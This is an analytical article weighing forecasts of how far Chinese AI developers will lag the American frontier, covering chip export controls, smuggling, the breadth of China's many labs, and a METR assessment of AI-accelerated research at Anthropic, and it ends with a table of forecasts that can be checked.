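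The essay mainly argues that a compute advantage compounds, because it leads to better algorithms and then to models that speed up research. It also forecasts that chip supplies will diverge, citing an estimate that Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's will halve to 2% in 2027.

By Gan's equation, an 11-fold compute gap, about the essay's figure under stricter controls, would produce a 12-month lag only if spillovers fell from 10% a month to about 2%. A 24-month lag would require a 16-fold gap even with no spillovers. The simplified equation leaves out the feedback from better models to faster research, which Anthropic expects to produce much of the lead. Without that feedback, the 12-month end of Anthropic's range would require very successful secrecy, and the 24-month end would require more than the policies it recommends.

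Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast and in its accusations of distillation, and it also asks the government to promote exports of American AI. Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) that Anthropic called for tighter controls again in July. Its commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Anthropic knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models.

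A bigger weakness is the choice of scenarios. The essay gives neither one a probability, and policy decides the outcome in both. It doesn't consider a world where the government closes the loopholes and Chinese developers stay close anyway, or one where the loopholes stay open but American models extend their lead through faster research. The essay's second scenario is also not much of a prediction, since Chinese models were already only a few months behind when Anthropic published the essay.

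### Many laboratories, tight budgets and Chinese chips

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) challenges forecasts of a long lag most directly. Three companies compete at the frontier in the United States, while dozens of companies in China build competitive models, some of them unexpected. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year its models processed nearly a fifth of the text going through OpenRouter. Gul writes that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders at everything, but expects different ones to lead in different capabilities, as ByteDance has in video.

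This fits the Colonel Blotto results for a leader with many small rivals. It's a reasonable forecast of targeted leads, but a weaker argument that the restrictions won't work. Gul points out that China has no single point of failure, so it could stay at the frontier even if one or two companies failed. But the November rule and the defenses against distillation affect many companies at once. Usage on OpenRouter reflects price as well as quality.

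Having many developers also divides China's chips among them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an older forecast, argued that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips to keep up. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. It estimated that China could probably already assemble 100,000 chips for a single run, and later perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 or more. By 2030, however, it expected a frontier run to need millions, and a mix of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

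The evidence since then is mixed. Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of China's largest, has only 81,000 H100 equivalents, while Seed has an estimated total of almost 900,000, much of it probably abroad. China could be hiding larger sites, as CSIS warned it might. Either way, the strategy that would give one Chinese developer the best chance of matching the frontier would leave fewer chips for the many specialists Gul describes.

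Scarcity may also make developers more efficient. Brookings attributes Chinese companies' pursuit of other kinds of progress partly to such constraints. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. That would offset part of Z.ai's delay, but the comparison is the company's own.

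Domestic chips are a slower remedy. Gul's best example is LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips and released in June 2026. LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese developer can train a popular model without Nvidia, but it doesn't show that Huawei and its competitors can make enough chips for dozens of companies.

Smuggling might replace more of the lost compute. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At the price per chip xAI paid for its first Colossus, $10 billion would buy hardware with nearly 300,000 chips. That is over three times DeepSeek's estimated fleet, measured in H100 equivalents.

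### Faster research at Anthropic

The lag could also grow because the leaders speed up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 with access to internal data and researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

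The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

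Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Still, if researchers work several times faster and the models improve only twice as fast, something else is limiting progress. Compute for experiments is an obvious candidate, and a developer with few chips would reach that limit sooner.

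If a leader gains 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index, twice the recent pace, while a follower that starts five points behind keeps gaining 14, the lag grows from about four months to eight after one year and fourteen after two. If AI also helps the follower gain 21 points a year, the lag is only five months after one year and eight after two. Whether followers speed up therefore matters as much as the leader's acceleration, but METR studied only Anthropic.

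One comparison in the assessment does seem to show Anthropic pulling away. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make its speed-up look bigger than it was.

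Readers can't settle this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions make the finding harder to trust. They also suggest that Anthropic believes it has methods worth hiding, and keeping them secret would lengthen its competitors' lag.

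The leaders might also choose to slow down. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so during METR's visit. The finding that Anthropic was still accelerating in October suggests that followers shouldn't rely on a slowdown.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Several of these forecasts state or imply a date. The table also includes scaling01's extrapolation from before the November rule, which has the earliest date.

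| Forecast | Measure | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot matches Mythos Preview | A score of about 161 on Epoch AI's index | Late December 2026 |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Its release date | End of March 2027 |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles | Release date of Kimi K4 | January 2027 on the old schedule, July 2027 or later if it doubles |
| China's lag grows to nine months | Time since a US model first reached the level of China's best new model | No deadline given; the end of 2027 seems fair |
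| The US leads by 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes | The same | During 2028 |
| A Chinese company is unlikely to overtake the US leaders | First place on a broad index | January 2029 to January 2031 |
| A frontier training run needs millions of chips | Chips used in the largest run | 2030 |

The release dates are the easiest to check, but they are weak evidence about causes. Kimi K4 could be late because Moonshot made it bigger, and Moonshot's forecast applies only if it loses all overseas compute. A better test of the rule would compare companies that depend on foreign rentals, such as Moonshot and MiniMax, with companies that can train on Chinese chips, such as Meituan. If rented compute matters as much as the sources fear, the companies that depend on it should fall behind the others during 2027.

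Anthropic's forecast is harder to test. If Chinese models are still five months behind in 2028, Anthropic can say that the government never really closed the loopholes. A fair test requires defining now what would count as closing them, for example a 90% fall in Chinese companies' rentals of computing power abroad.

The Beijing estimate is a probability, so no single outcome can prove it wrong, although a Chinese company in first place by 2029 would suggest it was too low. Gul gives neither a deadline nor a list of capabilities. Anyone testing Gul's argument should choose the categories in advance, because new leaderboards appear often and some Chinese company will top a few of them.

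METR made no forecast, but if the faster pace it found holds, Anthropic's models should gain about twice as many points on the index in the year to October 2027 as in a typical year before October 2025. Public scores will show this only if Anthropic keeps releasing its best models. METR avoided that problem by dating each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but outsiders can repeat the measurement only if Anthropic gives them the dates and scores.
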